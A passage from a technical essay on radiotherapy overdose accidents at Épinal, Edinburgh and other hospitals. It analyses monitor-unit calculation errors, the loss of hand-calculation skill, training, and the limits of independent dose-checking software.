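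That summer one of the oncologists and the physicist reviewed the files and found the error. By then the hospital was replacing the planning program, which ended the overdoses on 1 August. The hospital's director learned of the accident in September 2005 and told seven patients before the end of the year. The other 16 patients known at the time were wrongly thought to be unharmed, and the hospital did not inform them within the legal time limit. National authorities did not learn of the accident until July 2006.

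The hospital's review missed one of the victims. In March 2007 IRSN telephoned 402 other men who had received prostate treatment there, and 378 answered its questions. One reported injuries so serious that IRSN examined his file. The sheets in it did not fit a treatment with fixed wedges, and computer records confirmed that he was a 24th victim.

The number of deaths also rose over the years, partly because patients died later and partly because the sources count different things:

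| Date | Source | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | Wack and Lalande | 23 | 4 by September 2006, from all causes |
| March 2007 | IRSN | 24 | Not given |
| Autumn 2012 | Medical testimony at the trial | 24 | 12, revised from 7 |
| 2018 | Vogin and colleagues | 24 | 13, including 10 after pelvic tissue death and 1 suicide |
| November 2023 | ASN | 24 | 10 from complications of the overdose |

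The last two rows agree if ASN counts only the ten deaths that followed the destruction of pelvic tissue.

ASN puts the overdose at 20 to 30%, but some men received much more. Vogin and colleagues give a range of 13 to 54%. *Circulating microvesicles correlate with radiation proctitis complication after radiotherapy*, a 2023 paper on the survivors, reports doses of 81 to 120 Gy where the oncologists had prescribed 69 to 78. As in Panama, larger fractions increased the harm. By the same formula, raising each fraction from 2 to 2.4 Gy adds 20% to the dose but does about as much late damage as 30% more radiation in 2 Gy fractions. The hospital also did not count several gray that the patients received from positioning images, an error that affected some 400 other men.

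In January 2013 a Paris court convicted the two oncologists and the physicist of involuntary homicide and injury, and sentenced each to 18 months in prison plus a suspended term. An appeal court reheard the case and set its ruling for April 2015, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The physicist's lawyer asked how someone who had been working alone in an understaffed department could be blamed for imprudence.

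### The older error, 1987 to 2000

The inquiries into the prostate patients led to a much larger group of patients. In July 2007, reviewers found in old files that one patient's monitor units had changed partway through treatment in July 2000 for no apparent reason. They asked a physicist from Nancy to investigate. The hospital's calculation had contained an error since 1987, which staff corrected in July 2000 but which did not become public for another seven years.

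In 1987 the department had moved to isocentric treatment, so the formula for the monitor units had to change. The department used a program written in-house, and whoever wrote it left out an inverse-square term. Breast cancer patients escaped because the hospital still treated them at a fixed skin distance. Bourguignon gives the overdose for each machine:

| Machine | Years | Patients | Overdose |
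|---|---|---|---|
| Saturne, 12 MV | 1987–1999 | 3,600 | 5.5% |
| Clinac, 6 MV | 1993–2000 | 1,100 | 3% |
| Clinac, 25 MV | 1999–2000 | 312 | 7.1% |

These percentages point to the missing term. It is probably the distance factor for isocentric treatment on a machine calibrated with the water surface at 100 cm:

((100 + m) ÷ 100)²

where m is the depth of greatest dose in centimetres. At 6 MV, m is 1.5 cm and the factor is Prado's 1.030. Depths of 2.7 and 3.5 cm, which are reasonable for the two higher energies, give 1.055 and 1.071. All three match the overdoses.

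North Staffordshire had made the opposite error five years earlier, during the same change of technique. Staff corrected for distance twice, and doses were 5 to 35% too low. In Épinal, the program left a correction out, and about 5,000 patients received 3 to 7% too much. The errors differed in size because the corrections covered different distances. North Staffordshire's correction allowed for the whole distance between the skin and its usual position, so the error grew with the depth of the tumour. Épinal's covered only the few centimetres between the surface and the point of greatest dose, so the error depended on the energy of the beam, not on the depth of the tumour.

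An overdose of 5.5% is too small for a doctor to notice in one patient. Vogin and colleagues and ASN attribute two deaths to it. (ASN's history dates the start to 1989, but Bourguignon and Vogin and colleagues both give 1987.)

In 1995 the hospital began measuring the dose on patients, and the readings disagreed with the program's calculations. Staff decided that the detector was wrongly set up and introduced a systematic correction that brought the readings roughly into line with the program. Bourguignon notes that they could have found the program's error then, five years before they did. After the correction, the measurements could no longer reveal that error, though they could still reveal a new one.

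The staff had some reason to suspect the detector's adjustment. Such detectors need correction factors anyway, this one was new, and the program had been in use for eight years. But they could have tested their interpretation by checking the readings for breast treatments, where the program's calculation was right. A badly adjusted detector would have misread those too. If those readings matched the program and only the others disagreed, the fault lay in the isocentric formula.

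Bourguignon does not mention any hand recalculation in those 13 years or explain how staff came to correct the program in 2000. A hand calculation could have revealed an error of 5.5%, but not if it used the department's own formula.

### What France then required

IRSN recommended in March 2007 that hospitals check the dose in several ways, including independent software and measurements on patients. That November the president of the French medical physicists' society, Thierry Sarrazin, told a parliamentary hearing that the society wanted a second calculation for every patient. According to the record of the hearing (Birraux, 2008, in *Radiothérapie*), the National Cancer Institute was already making a second calculation a condition for approving a department, along with measurements on patients and two radiographers at the treatment machine.

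The health minister announced 33 national measures two weeks later. The institute published 17 approval criteria in December, and departments had until 2011 to comply. ASN began inspecting every department each year, and the minister set out to increase the number of medical physicists from 300 to 600 by 2012. Adding physicists may have mattered as much as the new checks, because someone has to update a check when the treatment changes.

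Sarrazin also wanted to ban home-made software, which had made the older error possible. The rules for medical devices did not cover programs written in hospitals because nobody sold them. But the physicist in Épinal had also written the safety programs in-house, and the hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, had used its own program to check a commercial planning system. The risk is greatest when a department relies on its own program for the treatment and has nothing independent to compare it with. A ban that also covered checking programs would remove some protection.

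In ASN's *Contrôle 185* (2009), the minister, Roselyne Bachelot-Narquin, wrote that measurements on patients would probably have limited or even prevented the accident in Épinal. The hospital had been making such measurements since 1995, but it had adjusted them to fit one error and abandoned them just before the next. Two IRSN directors pointed out in the same issue that the method worked for conventional treatments but still needed development for intensity-modulated ones. A department adopting those techniques in 2009 could therefore have a check that did not fit the new treatment, as Épinal had in 2004.

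According to ASN's 2023 history, the second calculation of monitor units already existed as a precaution in 2004, and the government decided to make it compulsory after the accident. The history describes the decisions of 2007, not the legal text in force, so it does not show whether the same wording applies to departments in 2025 and 2026. The supervising body changed in January 2025, when ASN and IRSN merged to form ASNR.

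## Did staff lose the skill to calculate, or only the habit?

In most of the accidents described so far, nobody tried to recalculate the dose by hand, so those accidents can't show whether anyone still could. The 2015 accident at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre is better evidence, because two radiographers did the calculation separately on paper and both got it wrong. A computer program then produced the correct result, but the staff overrode it.

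### The calculation in Edinburgh

The patient had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and a fragment of a collapsed vertebra in the neck was causing pain and disability. To relieve these symptoms, the oncologist prescribed 20 Gy in five daily fractions. The hospital gave most such treatments with one beam from behind, but for this patient that beam might have damaged the salivary glands as it left through the mouth. The oncologist therefore chose two opposed beams, one from each side of the neck.

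Each beam had to supply half the dose, or 1,000 cGy over the whole course. The depth dose was 82.6% and the machine gave 0.983 cGy per monitor unit (MU), so the setting for each beam in each fraction should have been

1,000 ÷ 0.826 ÷ 0.983 ÷ 5 = 246 MU

The Scottish Government's inspector set the calculation out this way in a suggested new form. The hospital's own method divided the full 2,000 cGy by twice the depth dose, and both radiographers forgot the doubling:

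2,000 ÷ 0.826 ÷ 0.983 ÷ 5 = 493 MU

From 14 to 18 September the patient received 40 Gy instead of 20. The harm probably more than doubled, because each fraction rose from 4 to 8 Gy. By the formula used earlier for Panama, the prescribed course would do about as much late damage as 28 Gy in 2 Gy fractions, and the delivered course as much as 88 Gy. (The constant in that formula varies between tissues, so these figures are only a guide.)

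### Forgetting, or doing the wrong familiar sum?

Between 2012 and 2015 the hospital gave 181 courses of radiotherapy to the neck vertebrae. It used a single beam from behind for 121 of them and two opposed beams at the fixed skin distance for 53, or about one a month across the whole department. The first radiographer recalled planning about five of the 53 correctly, and the second between three and eight, so each did this calculation roughly once a year.

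The Scottish Government's inspector said that people can forget what they have learned if they don't practise it regularly, especially if the steps are complex or not intuitive. This calculation was simple, but doubling the depth dose is not obvious. Most people would more naturally split the dose between the two beams. It also didn't help that the prescription sheet had no line for the number of beams.

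The wrong answer, 493 MU, is exactly right for one beam that delivers the whole 400 cGy fraction at that depth. The radiographers had in effect calculated a single-beam treatment, which their department gave more than twice as often.

That looks more like a familiar routine used in the wrong place than a lost skill. Both radiographers told the inspector that they knew the two ways of doing the calculation, and agreed they would have been less likely to make a mistake if they had had to divide the dose between the beams. Neither had opened the written procedure, because the calculation seemed too easy to need it, whereas someone who knew they had forgotten the method would have looked it up.

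Two identical errors are also hard to explain by individual forgetting. Suppose each person forgets the doubling once in 100 calculations, independently of the other. The chance that both forget it for the same patient at least once in 53 treatments is then about 0.5%. If each person forgets it once in ten, the chance rises to about 41%, but the two would also have disagreed over roughly ten of the 53 patients, and everyone would have known that the doubling was easy to forget. Yet the only explanation either radiographer could give for the shared error was the awkward method. The two slips were probably not independent. Both radiographers used the same method and similar tables, and both had far more practice with single beams.

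The department's history does not fit a steady decline in hand calculation, since staff probably did more of it in 2015 than in 2012. Until autumn 2013, according to the Scottish Government, they used two programs written in-house, "T" and "Check", as part of calculating and checking. The hospital then acquired new accelerators, and nobody was certain that "T" was suitable for them. A memo instructed the radiographers to do both calculations from the tables, so they had gone back to paper two years before the accident. But the person calculating and the person checking now used the same method, and the inspector thought it highly unlikely that they would have reached the same wrong answer with different methods and separate data.

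The radiographers who operated the machine might still have noticed the number. When the inspector asked why they had missed it, they said they had probably been concentrating on positioning a patient in poor condition and on the daily images. They may also have missed it because 493 MU would have looked normal to anyone used to single-beam neck treatments.

### Why the staff overruled the software

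The hospital checked its hand calculations with RadCalc, a commercial program that calculates the monitor units from the prescription. A third radiographer transferred the patient's data correctly. RadCalc used 200 cGy for each beam and showed that the hand calculation was 100% too high. The hospital's limit for a difference between the two calculations was 2.5%.

The radiographers believed that RadCalc did not work well for opposed beams at a fixed skin distance. The department had gradually changed nearly all its two-beam treatments to isocentric ones, and only those for the neck vertebrae and the whole brain still used a fixed skin distance, for what staff called historical reasons. For these treatments the hospital's instructions required extra steps on the screen, such as copying a reference point, moving it to the middle of the neck and typing in new distances. One radiographer told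 the Scottish Government's inspector that it felt as if "you have to make the RadCalc fit the calculation". But the calculation on paper was easy, and two people had agreed on it.

Staff had some reason to blame the program. Suppose RadCalc gave a false alarm in one out of five treatments of this kind, and two radiographers agreed on a wrong figure in one out of 100. There would then be about 20 false alarms for every real one, and staff who blamed the program would usually be right. But the size of the disagreement should have made them stop. In a treatment with two beams, a factor of exactly two suggests that someone counted the full dose for each beam instead of dividing it between them. The error could have been in either calculation, but checking the prescription would have shown which one was wrong in a minute or two.

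Instead, the staff looked for the fault in RadCalc. A fourth radiographer tried to resolve the difference, and then a physicist took over. At some point somebody changed the dose entered for each beam from 200 to 400 cGy. RadCalc then calculated 488 MU, 1% below the hand calculation, and the staff accepted this as confirmation. Nobody could remember making the change, and the physicist was fairly certain of not having made it. With the correct entry, RadCalc would have calculated half of 488, or 244 MU, which is within 1% of the correct hand calculation.

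The Scottish Government's inspector found a plausible explanation in the instructions. They required the user to enter the prescribed dose per fraction, which meant the dose from one beam but could easily be read as the whole 400 cGy. The hospital had also rewritten them a few days before the physicist went on holiday, and the inspector found no evidence that anyone had been retrained.

Two signs of the mistake remained. When the inspector's team repeated the change, RadCalc showed a warning that the beams together now gave 800 cGy per fraction, twice the prescription. The physicist said this warning sometimes appeared when a plan had several reference points, so it had caused no alarm. It also disappeared as soon as the user made a change on another screen. A different screen, which staff saved with the patient's plan, showed the dose in the neck as 200% of the prescribed dose.

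RadCalc's manufacturer said that the program was well suited to these treatments and that the hospital had been using it in an unnecessarily complicated way. Staff could have marked the middle of the neck in the planning system and imported that point, avoiding most of the extra steps. Much of the awkwardness that staff blamed on the program therefore came from the department's own procedure.

The inspector found no negligence. According to the Scottish Government, the staff believed they had enough training and experience for the work, but the investigation indicated otherwise. The first radiographer had completed the hand-calculation training that the employer considered adequate. The two divisions involved had different arrangements for RadCalc training, and neither separately authorised its staff to use the program. The radiographers could operate RadCalc but had a limited understanding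 of how it calculated.

### Three explanations for the wider record

The Edinburgh case shows signs of three different problems. Staff may lose a skill they once had, they may never have understood the program they use, or their hospital may lack a procedure requiring someone to recalculate the dose. Only the first is deskilling in the usual sense. The distinction matters in practice because more practice with tables does little for someone who misunderstands the program, and a skilled department can still harm patients if nobody has to use the skill.

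| Accident | Had staff lost the skill? | What did they not understand? | Which procedure was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Staffordshire | Unlikely in 1982, when they had only just stopped calculating by hand | The program already corrected for distance | A full recalculation from the prescription |
| Panama | Unknown, because nobody at the hospital recalculated | How the program handled blocks entered as two loops | A test of the new method and a recalculation for each patient |
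| Glasgow | No sign of it: the multiplication was correct | Whether the printed figure was for 1 Gy or the full dose | A single method for all plans |
| Épinal, 2004 | Unknown | Which wedge setting to choose in the program | Checks adapted to the new technique |
| Edinburgh | Possibly | How RadCalc used the dose entered for each beam | A second calculation by a different method |

North Staffordshire is the best-known accident of this kind, but it is the one that deskilling explains least well. If the radiographers had forgotten how to correct for distance, the patients would have received the right dose. Nobody tested whether staff in 1991 could still have calculated an isocentric treatment from the tables, and people who joined the department after 1982 may never have learned how.

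The IAEA's Event 30, in which a technologist found two years of wedge errors while practising for an examination, is harder to classify. A student's knowledge was enough to find the errors, so the department mainly lacked the habit of checking. But the technologist had practised recently, and it is unclear whether colleagues could have done the same calculation if asked.

Event 30 and the Edinburgh accident help answer this question because someone at each hospital attempted a full hand calculation, successfully in one case but not in the other. The remaining accidents could have happened whether staff had lost the skill or had kept it but had no reason to use it. On this evidence, missing procedures and poor understanding of the software explain more of the harm than loss of the ability to calculate by hand.

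Staff who lose the habit of calculating can eventually lose the skill too. A department that stops recalculating could easily start again a year later. After 20 years, many of the people who used to do it will have retired, the tables may describe machines the department no longer has, and nobody will have a feel for what a normal answer looks like. Staff probably lose that feel first, because they get it only from seeing many correct answers for the same kind of treatment.

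### What have studies measured?

No published study appears to have measured how the ability to calculate monitor units by hand has changed over time, though existing studies each measure something related. To measure the change, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over several years, or give the same problems to comparable staff in different decades.

A survey from the early 1990s could have served as a baseline for later comparison. For *A survey of methods to calculate monitor settings* (1994), Bjarngard, Bar-Deroma and Corrao sent a hypothetical patient case to 94 institutions that treated children with cancer and asked them to calculate the monitor units or treatment time for beams with corner blocks. The answers took a long time to review because the institutions used such varied methods and sometimes had different names for the same quantity. But Bjarngard and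 colleagues found no serious systematic errors. Sending out the same case today would show whether institutions still do as well, but not how well an individual calculates, since a department can give its best person the job.

Other figures concern the habit rather than the skill. Radformation (2021), a company that sells radiotherapy software, cites a 2013 survey in which 86.5% of respondents used independent hand calculations to find the monitor units for electron treatments. These treatments use a beam of electrons instead of X-rays and suit shallow tumours. The other 13.5% of respondents used the planning system's result. Hand calculation was therefore still routine for some treatments more than 40 years after the first commercial planning system, although the figure doesn't cover X-ray beams, which most patients receive.

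*Factors Influencing Radiation Therapists' Perceptions of Performing Manual Monitor Unit Calculations*, by Lam, Tan and colleagues in Toronto, examined how radiation therapists (the North American term for radiographers) regarded manual calculation in a computer-based workplace. Attitudes matter, since confidence was part of why the Edinburgh radiographers went wrong, but they are a poor guide to whether someone will calculate correctly.

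*An Evaluation of Health Numeracy among Radiation Therapists and Dosimetrists* (Peters, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) tested staff with 23 multiple-choice questions about numbers in a medical setting. The test went to 14,228 American therapists and dosimetrists, and 662 finished it. The maximum score was 20, because three questions appeared in both gray and centigray and only one version of each counted. The median score was 18, compared with an average of about 13 in the general population. The staff did best on number sense and on reading tables and graphs, the two abilities that a hand calculation needs most. But about a sixth scored 15 or less, and 15 was the average for a group of first-year sociology students.

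People who had been in practice longer scored slightly lower (a correlation of −0.18), but this is weak evidence of decline. Length of practice was no longer a significant predictor when Peters and colleagues analysed several characteristics together. They also point out that entry requirements have risen, so older staff may have started with less mathematics rather than forgotten it. Fewer than 5% of those invited finished the test, and people who dislike numbers were probably more likely to ignore the email. None of the questions asked for a full monitor unit calculation, so someone with a high score might still forget a wedge factor when doing one.

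The closest thing to a study of lost skill concerns a different kind of planning, for brachytherapy, in which staff place a radioactive source inside or next to the tumour. In *An assessment of skill erosion on high‐dose rate brachytherapy treatment planning* (2025), DiCostanzo, Allen and colleagues asked 12 physicists at Ohio State University to plan treatment for nine patients with cervical cancer, and to do it again two months later. Five were working in the brachytherapy service at the time. The other seven had once been judged competent but had not planned such a treatment for at least six months.

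Plans made by the seven who had been away varied more than the active group's on 10 of 19 measures, though the differences were small. Practice seemed to matter more for harder steps. To prepare a plan, a physicist marks the position of the applicator that will hold the source. Both groups marked its straight tube consistently, but those who had been away were less consistent with the curved ring. A doctor reviewed 48 plans without knowing who had made them. The doctor judged 17 of the active group's 20 plans (85%) and 21 of the other group's 28 (75%) acceptable without changes. With so few plans, chance could easily produce that difference.

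DiCostanzo and colleagues conclude that planning skill does erode, and believe that theirs is the first study of the question in radiotherapy planning. Their result supports this conclusion but doesn't establish it. They compared two groups of people rather than the same people before and after a break, so the seven may have been less consistent planners all along. They also measured mainly how much the plans varied, and consistent plans can still be poor. All of the physicists used a computer, so the study can't show how quickly people forget how to calculate by hand.

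### Do new staff still learn it?

Hand calculation has survived in training. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) revised its curriculum for hospital residencies in 2025, partly to remove outdated approaches. *AAPM Task Group No. 249.B* (Nye, Dugas and colleagues, 2025) still lists manual monitor unit calculations first under treatment planning and does not mark them as optional. It also includes secondary monitor unit calculations in plan review. But Nye and colleagues note that no standard scale exists for assessing residents, so programmes that teach the subject can accept quite different levels of ability.

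The National School of Healthcare Science's *Training activity information* requires British trainees in healthcare science to calculate static-beam plans by hand repeatedly, in a range of situations, and compare the answers with the planning system's. They must also consider where the beam data came from, what the program's limitations are, and how they would look for the cause of a significant difference between the two answers. This is close to what was needed in Edinburgh, where four radiographers and a physicist faced such a difference and never went back to the hand calculation. However, the training is for scientists, and radiographers had done the hand calculation in Edinburgh.

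American dosimetry students also practise calculating by hand. A 2015 log of student cases from the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse has separate entries for hand and computer calculations for treating the brain and spine, the type of treatment in which Glasgow's planners scaled the monitor units twice. According to Vivian's *CMD*, a guide on a recruitment website, the certifying examination for American dosimetrists gives 15% of its marks to methods of dose calculation and 40% to treatment planning. It is unclear how much of that 15% requires calculation by hand.

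There is a reasonable case for dropping hand calculation from training. Nobody can calculate a modulated beam by hand in a practical time, so trainees spend hours on a method they can't use for many of their patients. Edinburgh also shows that a rarely used hand calculation may be less reliable than the program checking it.

The case for keeping hand calculation in training is stronger than the case for dropping it, mainly because it prepares staff to question the planning system. A person who has worked from a prescription to the monitor units knows which corrections belong in the answer, and can ask whether the program has already made them. A trainee who learns only to operate the software has little reason to ask. In the North Staffordshire and Glasgow accidents, staff applied corrections that the program had already made. Skill with tables was not enough to make them check, so the comparison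 with the planning system in the British training is at least as valuable as the arithmetic. Some hospitals also need hand calculations because staff occasionally have to treat an emergency without a full plan, and Peters and colleagues mention calculation errors in such treatments among the incidents reported in the United States.

### Keeping a skill that people seldom use

If trainees still learn hand calculation, any loss of the skill more likely happens after they qualify. Pavord, Birnbaum and colleagues (2016), in *A report from the AAPM Subcommittee on Guidelines for Competency Evaluation*, argue that board certification does not by itself make a physicist competent at a particular task in a particular hospital, and that a physicist who once mastered a task may not stay competent without practice. They suggest that hospitals set a minimum number of procedures a year for each physicist,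 such as 12 second checks of treatment plans and 50 chart checks. A physicist who falls short would have to repeat the process for new staff, which includes watching the procedure and then doing it under supervision. *Internal Qualification and Credentialing of Radiation Oncology Physicists* proposes a similar system with quarterly quotas, in which physicists can restore a lapsed competence by completing some supervised cases.

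The numbers are examples with little research behind them. Pavord and colleagues acknowledge that few suitable studies exist on maintaining such technical skills. A quota for second checks may also fail to preserve hand calculation, because a physicist could complete all 12 checks with a program.

The Edinburgh inspector made a more specific proposal in the Scottish Government report, which suggests that the hospital consider requiring a record of at least three actual or practice calculations in the previous year for tasks that staff perform infrequently. The department gave about 13 opposed-beam neck treatments a year at the fixed skin distance. If two people calculated each one, there would be 26 calculations, enough for eight people to do three each. Anyone else would need practice cases. These take only a few minutes each, so three a year is a small burden. It is also more than twice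 as often as the first radiographer had been doing the calculation.

Practice cases have an advantage over real ones if someone already knows the right answer. Pavord and colleagues warn that a person who does a task badly will keep doing it badly without feedback. In Edinburgh the normal feedback was a colleague's agreement, and on this occasion the colleague had made the same mistake. A practice case with an independently worked answer would have revealed the mistake.

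More practice might have prevented the accident, but the inspector also recommended changes that depend less on memory. In the suggested new form, the planner first writes down how much each beam contributes, 1,000 cGy from the right and 1,000 from the left, so nobody has to remember to double anything. The second person would use a different method. If RadCalc's result differed by more than the permitted amount for no obvious reason, staff would have to go back to the source data and the hand calculation.

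The Scottish Government report also recommends comparing each setting with a stored list of normal values before the first fraction, by eye or electronically. In both Edinburgh and Glasgow, the monitor units were far higher than usual for the treatment. Such a list could partly replace the sense of normal values that staff no longer get from daily calculation, but it would have to distinguish between beam arrangements, because 493 MU would have fallen within a single range covering all 4 Gy neck treatments.

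## Does checking software do what the hand calculation did?

RadCalc, the program that staff in Edinburgh overruled, is one of several that now do the second calculation. In 2012 AAPM's Task Group 219, which was preparing guidance on checks for modulated beams, surveyed the association's members. They named RadCalc more often than any other commercial checking program, and they generally used some such program for most of their modulated plans. (The page of the group's report with these results also appears in Mechalakos, Dieterich and colleagues' *Electronic charting of radiation therapy planning and treatment* (2021).)

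### How the software works

The planning system exports the finished plan as files containing the CT images, the organ outlines, the direction and shape of each beam, the monitor units (MU) and the calculated dose. The checking program reads these files, recalculates the dose with its own model of the treatment machine, and compares the two results. If they differ by more than the department's limit, the program flags the plan and a physicist looks for the reason.

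The simplest programs are hand calculations in electronic form, and a department can still write one itself. *Comparison of an in-house developed monitor unit double-check program* (Slassi, Ouabi and El Khayati, 2019) describes one from Rabat that uses a database of measured quantities. Its results agreed with the planning system's to within 3% for regular, off-centre and irregular fields.

More than half of the AAPM members who answered a survey in 2012 checked the dose at a single point, as a colleague calculating by hand from tables would have done. Only 6% compared the dose throughout the volume. About 31% used no checking program for volumetric-modulated arc therapy (VMAT), in which the machine turns around the patient with the beam on while the leaves move. Task Group 219 warned in 2021 that these figures were old and that many more departments had since adopted VMAT and whole-volume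 programs.

In the early years of modulated treatment, a department needed a second planning system to recalculate the whole dose distribution. *Comparison of dose calculated by an intensity modulated radiotherapy treatment planning system* dismisses this as too expensive and too much extra work for planners. Newer checking programs routinely recalculate the whole distribution. Some use the Monte Carlo method, which simulates a very large number of X-rays passing through the patient's CT images and adds up the energy they deposit. These programs can therefore allow for lung and bone.

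A whole-volume program has to compare hundreds of thousands of doses, so it needs a rule for deciding whether two dose maps agree. The usual one is the *gamma index*. For each point in one map, the program searches the other map for the point that makes this quantity smallest:

G = √((distance ÷ allowed distance)² + (dose difference ÷ allowed difference)²)

The point passes if G is 1 or less. Suppose the limits are 3% and 3 mm, and the two maps differ by 6% at some point, but the second map has the same dose 2 mm away as the first map has at that point. G is then at most 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, so the point passes. This is sensible near the edge of a beam, where the dose falls so steeply that a tiny shift produces a large percentage difference. A plan usually passes if at least 95% of its points do.

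The rule can miss a uniform error that a hand calculation would catch. If the dose is 2.5% too high everywhere, G is at most 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83 at every point, so the plan scores 100%. A comparison at one point with a 2% limit would flag it. The 5% of points that may fail can also lie close together. In two litres of tissue they would add up to 100 cm³, which is larger than many tumours. Departments can guard against both problems by checking the tumour dose separately. The software described in *A hybrid method to improve efficiency of patient specific SRS and SBRT* can also report the difference in the target's mean dose, and in the dose that at least 95% of the target receives.

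### How much disagreement is acceptable?

When two people calculated by hand from the same tables, their answers should have matched apart from rounding, and any larger difference meant that someone had made a mistake. A checking program usually has a simpler model than the planning system, so two correct answers can differ by a few per cent. AAPM's Task Group 114 gave guidance on this problem for conventional plans in 2011, and Task Group 219 did so for modulated plans in 2021. Both groups treated the second calculation as a search for differences too large to come from the models alone.

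In its summary of the 2021 report, AAPM describes the programs as one part of a wider quality assurance programme and promises "clinically reasonable action levels", meaning limits beyond which staff should investigate. According to *Generation, validation, and benchmarking of a commercial independent Monte Carlo calculation beam*, the levels for a check at one point depend on whether the tissue is uniform, whether the figure is for one beam or the whole plan, whether the dose there is high or low, and how steeply the dose changes.

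For intensity-modulated plans with fixed beams, 51% of respondents in 2012 used a limit of 5%, the figure AAPM had recommended in 1994 for much simpler treatments. For VMAT, 34% had no specified limit. Without one, somebody has to decide for each patient whether a difference matters, and is likely to decide that it doesn't when the patient is already waiting.

The Hamilton series of 1998 to 2001 shows what the choice of limit means in practice. Chan and colleagues published the average difference and the spread for each part of the body. If the differences follow a bell curve, one can estimate how many correct beams each limit would have flagged:

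| Site | Beams | Average difference | Standard deviation | Flagged at 2% | Flagged at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 3,577 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2% | None |
| Rectum | 1,948 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 13% | Almost none |
| Brain | 741 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 19% | Almost none |
| Breast | 7,510 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 33% | 1% |

With a 2% limit, the department would have had nearly 3,000 false alarms in three and a half years, or three or four every working day, too many for staff to keep investigating properly. A 5% limit would have reduced them to about 20 a year, but would also have let real errors through. If a fault made the planning system's figure for a prostate beam 4% too low, the two calculations would differ by about 3%, and the beam would pass even though that result was eight standard deviations from the usual one. A department that keeps records like Hamilton's can set a narrow limit for the prostate,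 centred on the usual difference of 1%, and a wider one for the breast.

### Shared data

Checking software can use the same wrong beam data as the planning system, just as two planners can use the same wrong table. The two programs generally need the same measurements, according to *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy*. Taking a second set of measurements is slow, so busy departments are tempted to copy the first.

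Outside auditors have found errors in the data. With support from the IAEA, they visited 60 radiotherapy centres in eight European countries between 2007 and 2012. They had each centre plan eight test treatments on a plastic chest with artificial lungs and bones, and then measured the dose. *Dosimetric inter-institutional comparison in European radiotherapy centres* (Gershkevitsh, Pesznyak and colleagues) reports problems that needed action in about 10% of 190 combinations of beam and calculation method. Half of these problems came from the planning system's beam data or beam model, and 39% came from the calibration of the machine.

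The auditors also compared 12 centres that had similar machines and used the same planning program and calculation method. After they removed the effect of calibration, the share of test points outside the limits still ranged up to 39%. The program was the same, so the differences came from what each centre had put into it.

A checking program that used data copied from the planning system would have agreed with it at all of those centres. Separate or published measurements might have exposed the errors. The auditors found typing errors in the data by comparing each centre's output and wedge factors with typical values for the same type of machine. A department can make the same comparison in an afternoon without measuring anything.

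Even careful departments share some data between the plan and the check. In Hamilton, Chan and colleagues used separately measured tables for most factors, but both calculations had the same dose per monitor unit under calibration conditions. Comparing the two could not reveal an error in that value, so the department needed another check of its calibration, such as the postal measurements that the IAEA made for the hospital in Panama.

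Adjusting the checking program until it agrees with the planning system is a subtler way to lose independence. Bismack, Dolan and colleagues (2022), in *Model refinement increases confidence levels and clinical agreement*, built models of nine accelerators for a checking program at a Detroit hospital group. Where necessary, they changed the settings that describe the collimator leaves to get better results. Some adjustment is unavoidable, because a badly fitted model would produce frequent false alarms. But if the planning system is the only standard, each adjustment may copy its faults into the check. Bismack and colleagues also compared the results with radiation-sensitive film, which responds to the actual beam. This is the right safeguard, provided that physicists rely on the film when the two programs disagree.

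### The same plan, the same company, the same person

Someone calculating by hand had to start from the prescription and the patient's measurements. Checking software starts from the plan, so if the planner has outlined the patient wrongly, the software uses the same wrong outline and reports the plan as consistent.

The accidents described earlier show how much this matters. Suppose that each hospital had owned a modern checking program, with its own beam data, that read plans directly from the planning system:

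| Accident | What the program would have read | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| North Staffordshire | The right monitor units, before staff corrected them again | No alarm |
| Glasgow | Monitor units that matched the dose in the plan, before staff multiplied them | No alarm |
| Épinal, 2004 | A consistent plan for a fixed wedge, which staff then delivered with a dynamic one | No alarm |
| IAEA's Event 24 | Monitor units based on wrong beam data | Alarm |
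| Panama | A treatment time twice as long as it should be | Alarm, unless the program misread the double loop in the same way |

In the first three cases, the computer plan was sound, or at least internally consistent, and the harm came from what people did next. A colleague who calculated the machine setting from the prescription and compared it with the one on the treatment sheet could have caught the first two errors. In Épinal, the colleague would also have had to know which wedge the machine would use.

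Many departments have since removed the steps that went wrong, because the planning system now sends its settings straight to the treatment machine. *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, the Royal College of Radiologists' 2008 guidance, cites abundant evidence that electronic transfer has reduced errors. But it also says that checks must cover the whole path from the prescription in gray to the monitor units delivered. A program can check the whole path if it reads the settings from the machine's own record and somebody enters the prescription separately.

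The company that makes the checking software may also make the detectors used to test it. *A hybrid method to improve efficiency of patient specific SRS and SBRT* describes a department that developed its checking models with Sun Nuclear, the software's manufacturer, with separate models for each of the two calculation methods in its planning system. The department tested the models with two Sun Nuclear detectors and against more than 100 approved plans. Working with the manufacturer gave the department expert help, and the planning system came from another company. But if Sun Nuclear's engineers misunderstood, say, how the leaves shape a small beam, the error could have affected both the models and the interpretation of the measurements. The risk would be greater if one company wrote both the planning system and the checking software, since its engineers might reuse the same code.

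One person may also run both programs. When the planner exports the plan, starts the check and looks at the result, no second person has read the prescription, so nobody else can notice if the planner misunderstood it. By 2008, the rules for cancer services in England required a checking method independent of both the planning computer and the person who had made the plan. They also required separate data and a defined tolerance, and put a medical physics expert in charge of the method.

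### A different way to the answer

*Towards Safer Radiotherapy* accepted that the second calculation could be done by hand from tables or with another program. It put more emphasis on how the check was done, and recommended that a different person do it, preferably with a different method and separate data.

They illustrate this with a reverse check, in which the checker starts from the planner's answer. A patient is to receive 30 Gy in 10 fractions at the middle of a chest 22 cm thick, from two opposed beams of 8.5 by 16 cm. The planner looks up the equivalent square, enters it with the chest thickness, and gets 189 MU for each beam. The checker then enters the two sides of the field, a depth of 11 cm, the expected dose of 3 Gy and the 189 MU. This time the program calculates the dose that 189 MU would deliver and shows how closely it matches 3 Gy. Staff recheck the data if the difference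 is above 2%, and the program issues an alert if it is above 5%.

The two calculations overlap only partly. The checker never uses the table of equivalent squares, so if the planner had read the wrong line in it, the checker would get a different answer. In Edinburgh, a checker who entered 493 MU and an expected dose of 4 Gy would have found that the two beams together delivered 8 Gy. But the reverse check protects against wrong beam data only if the second calculation uses separate tables.

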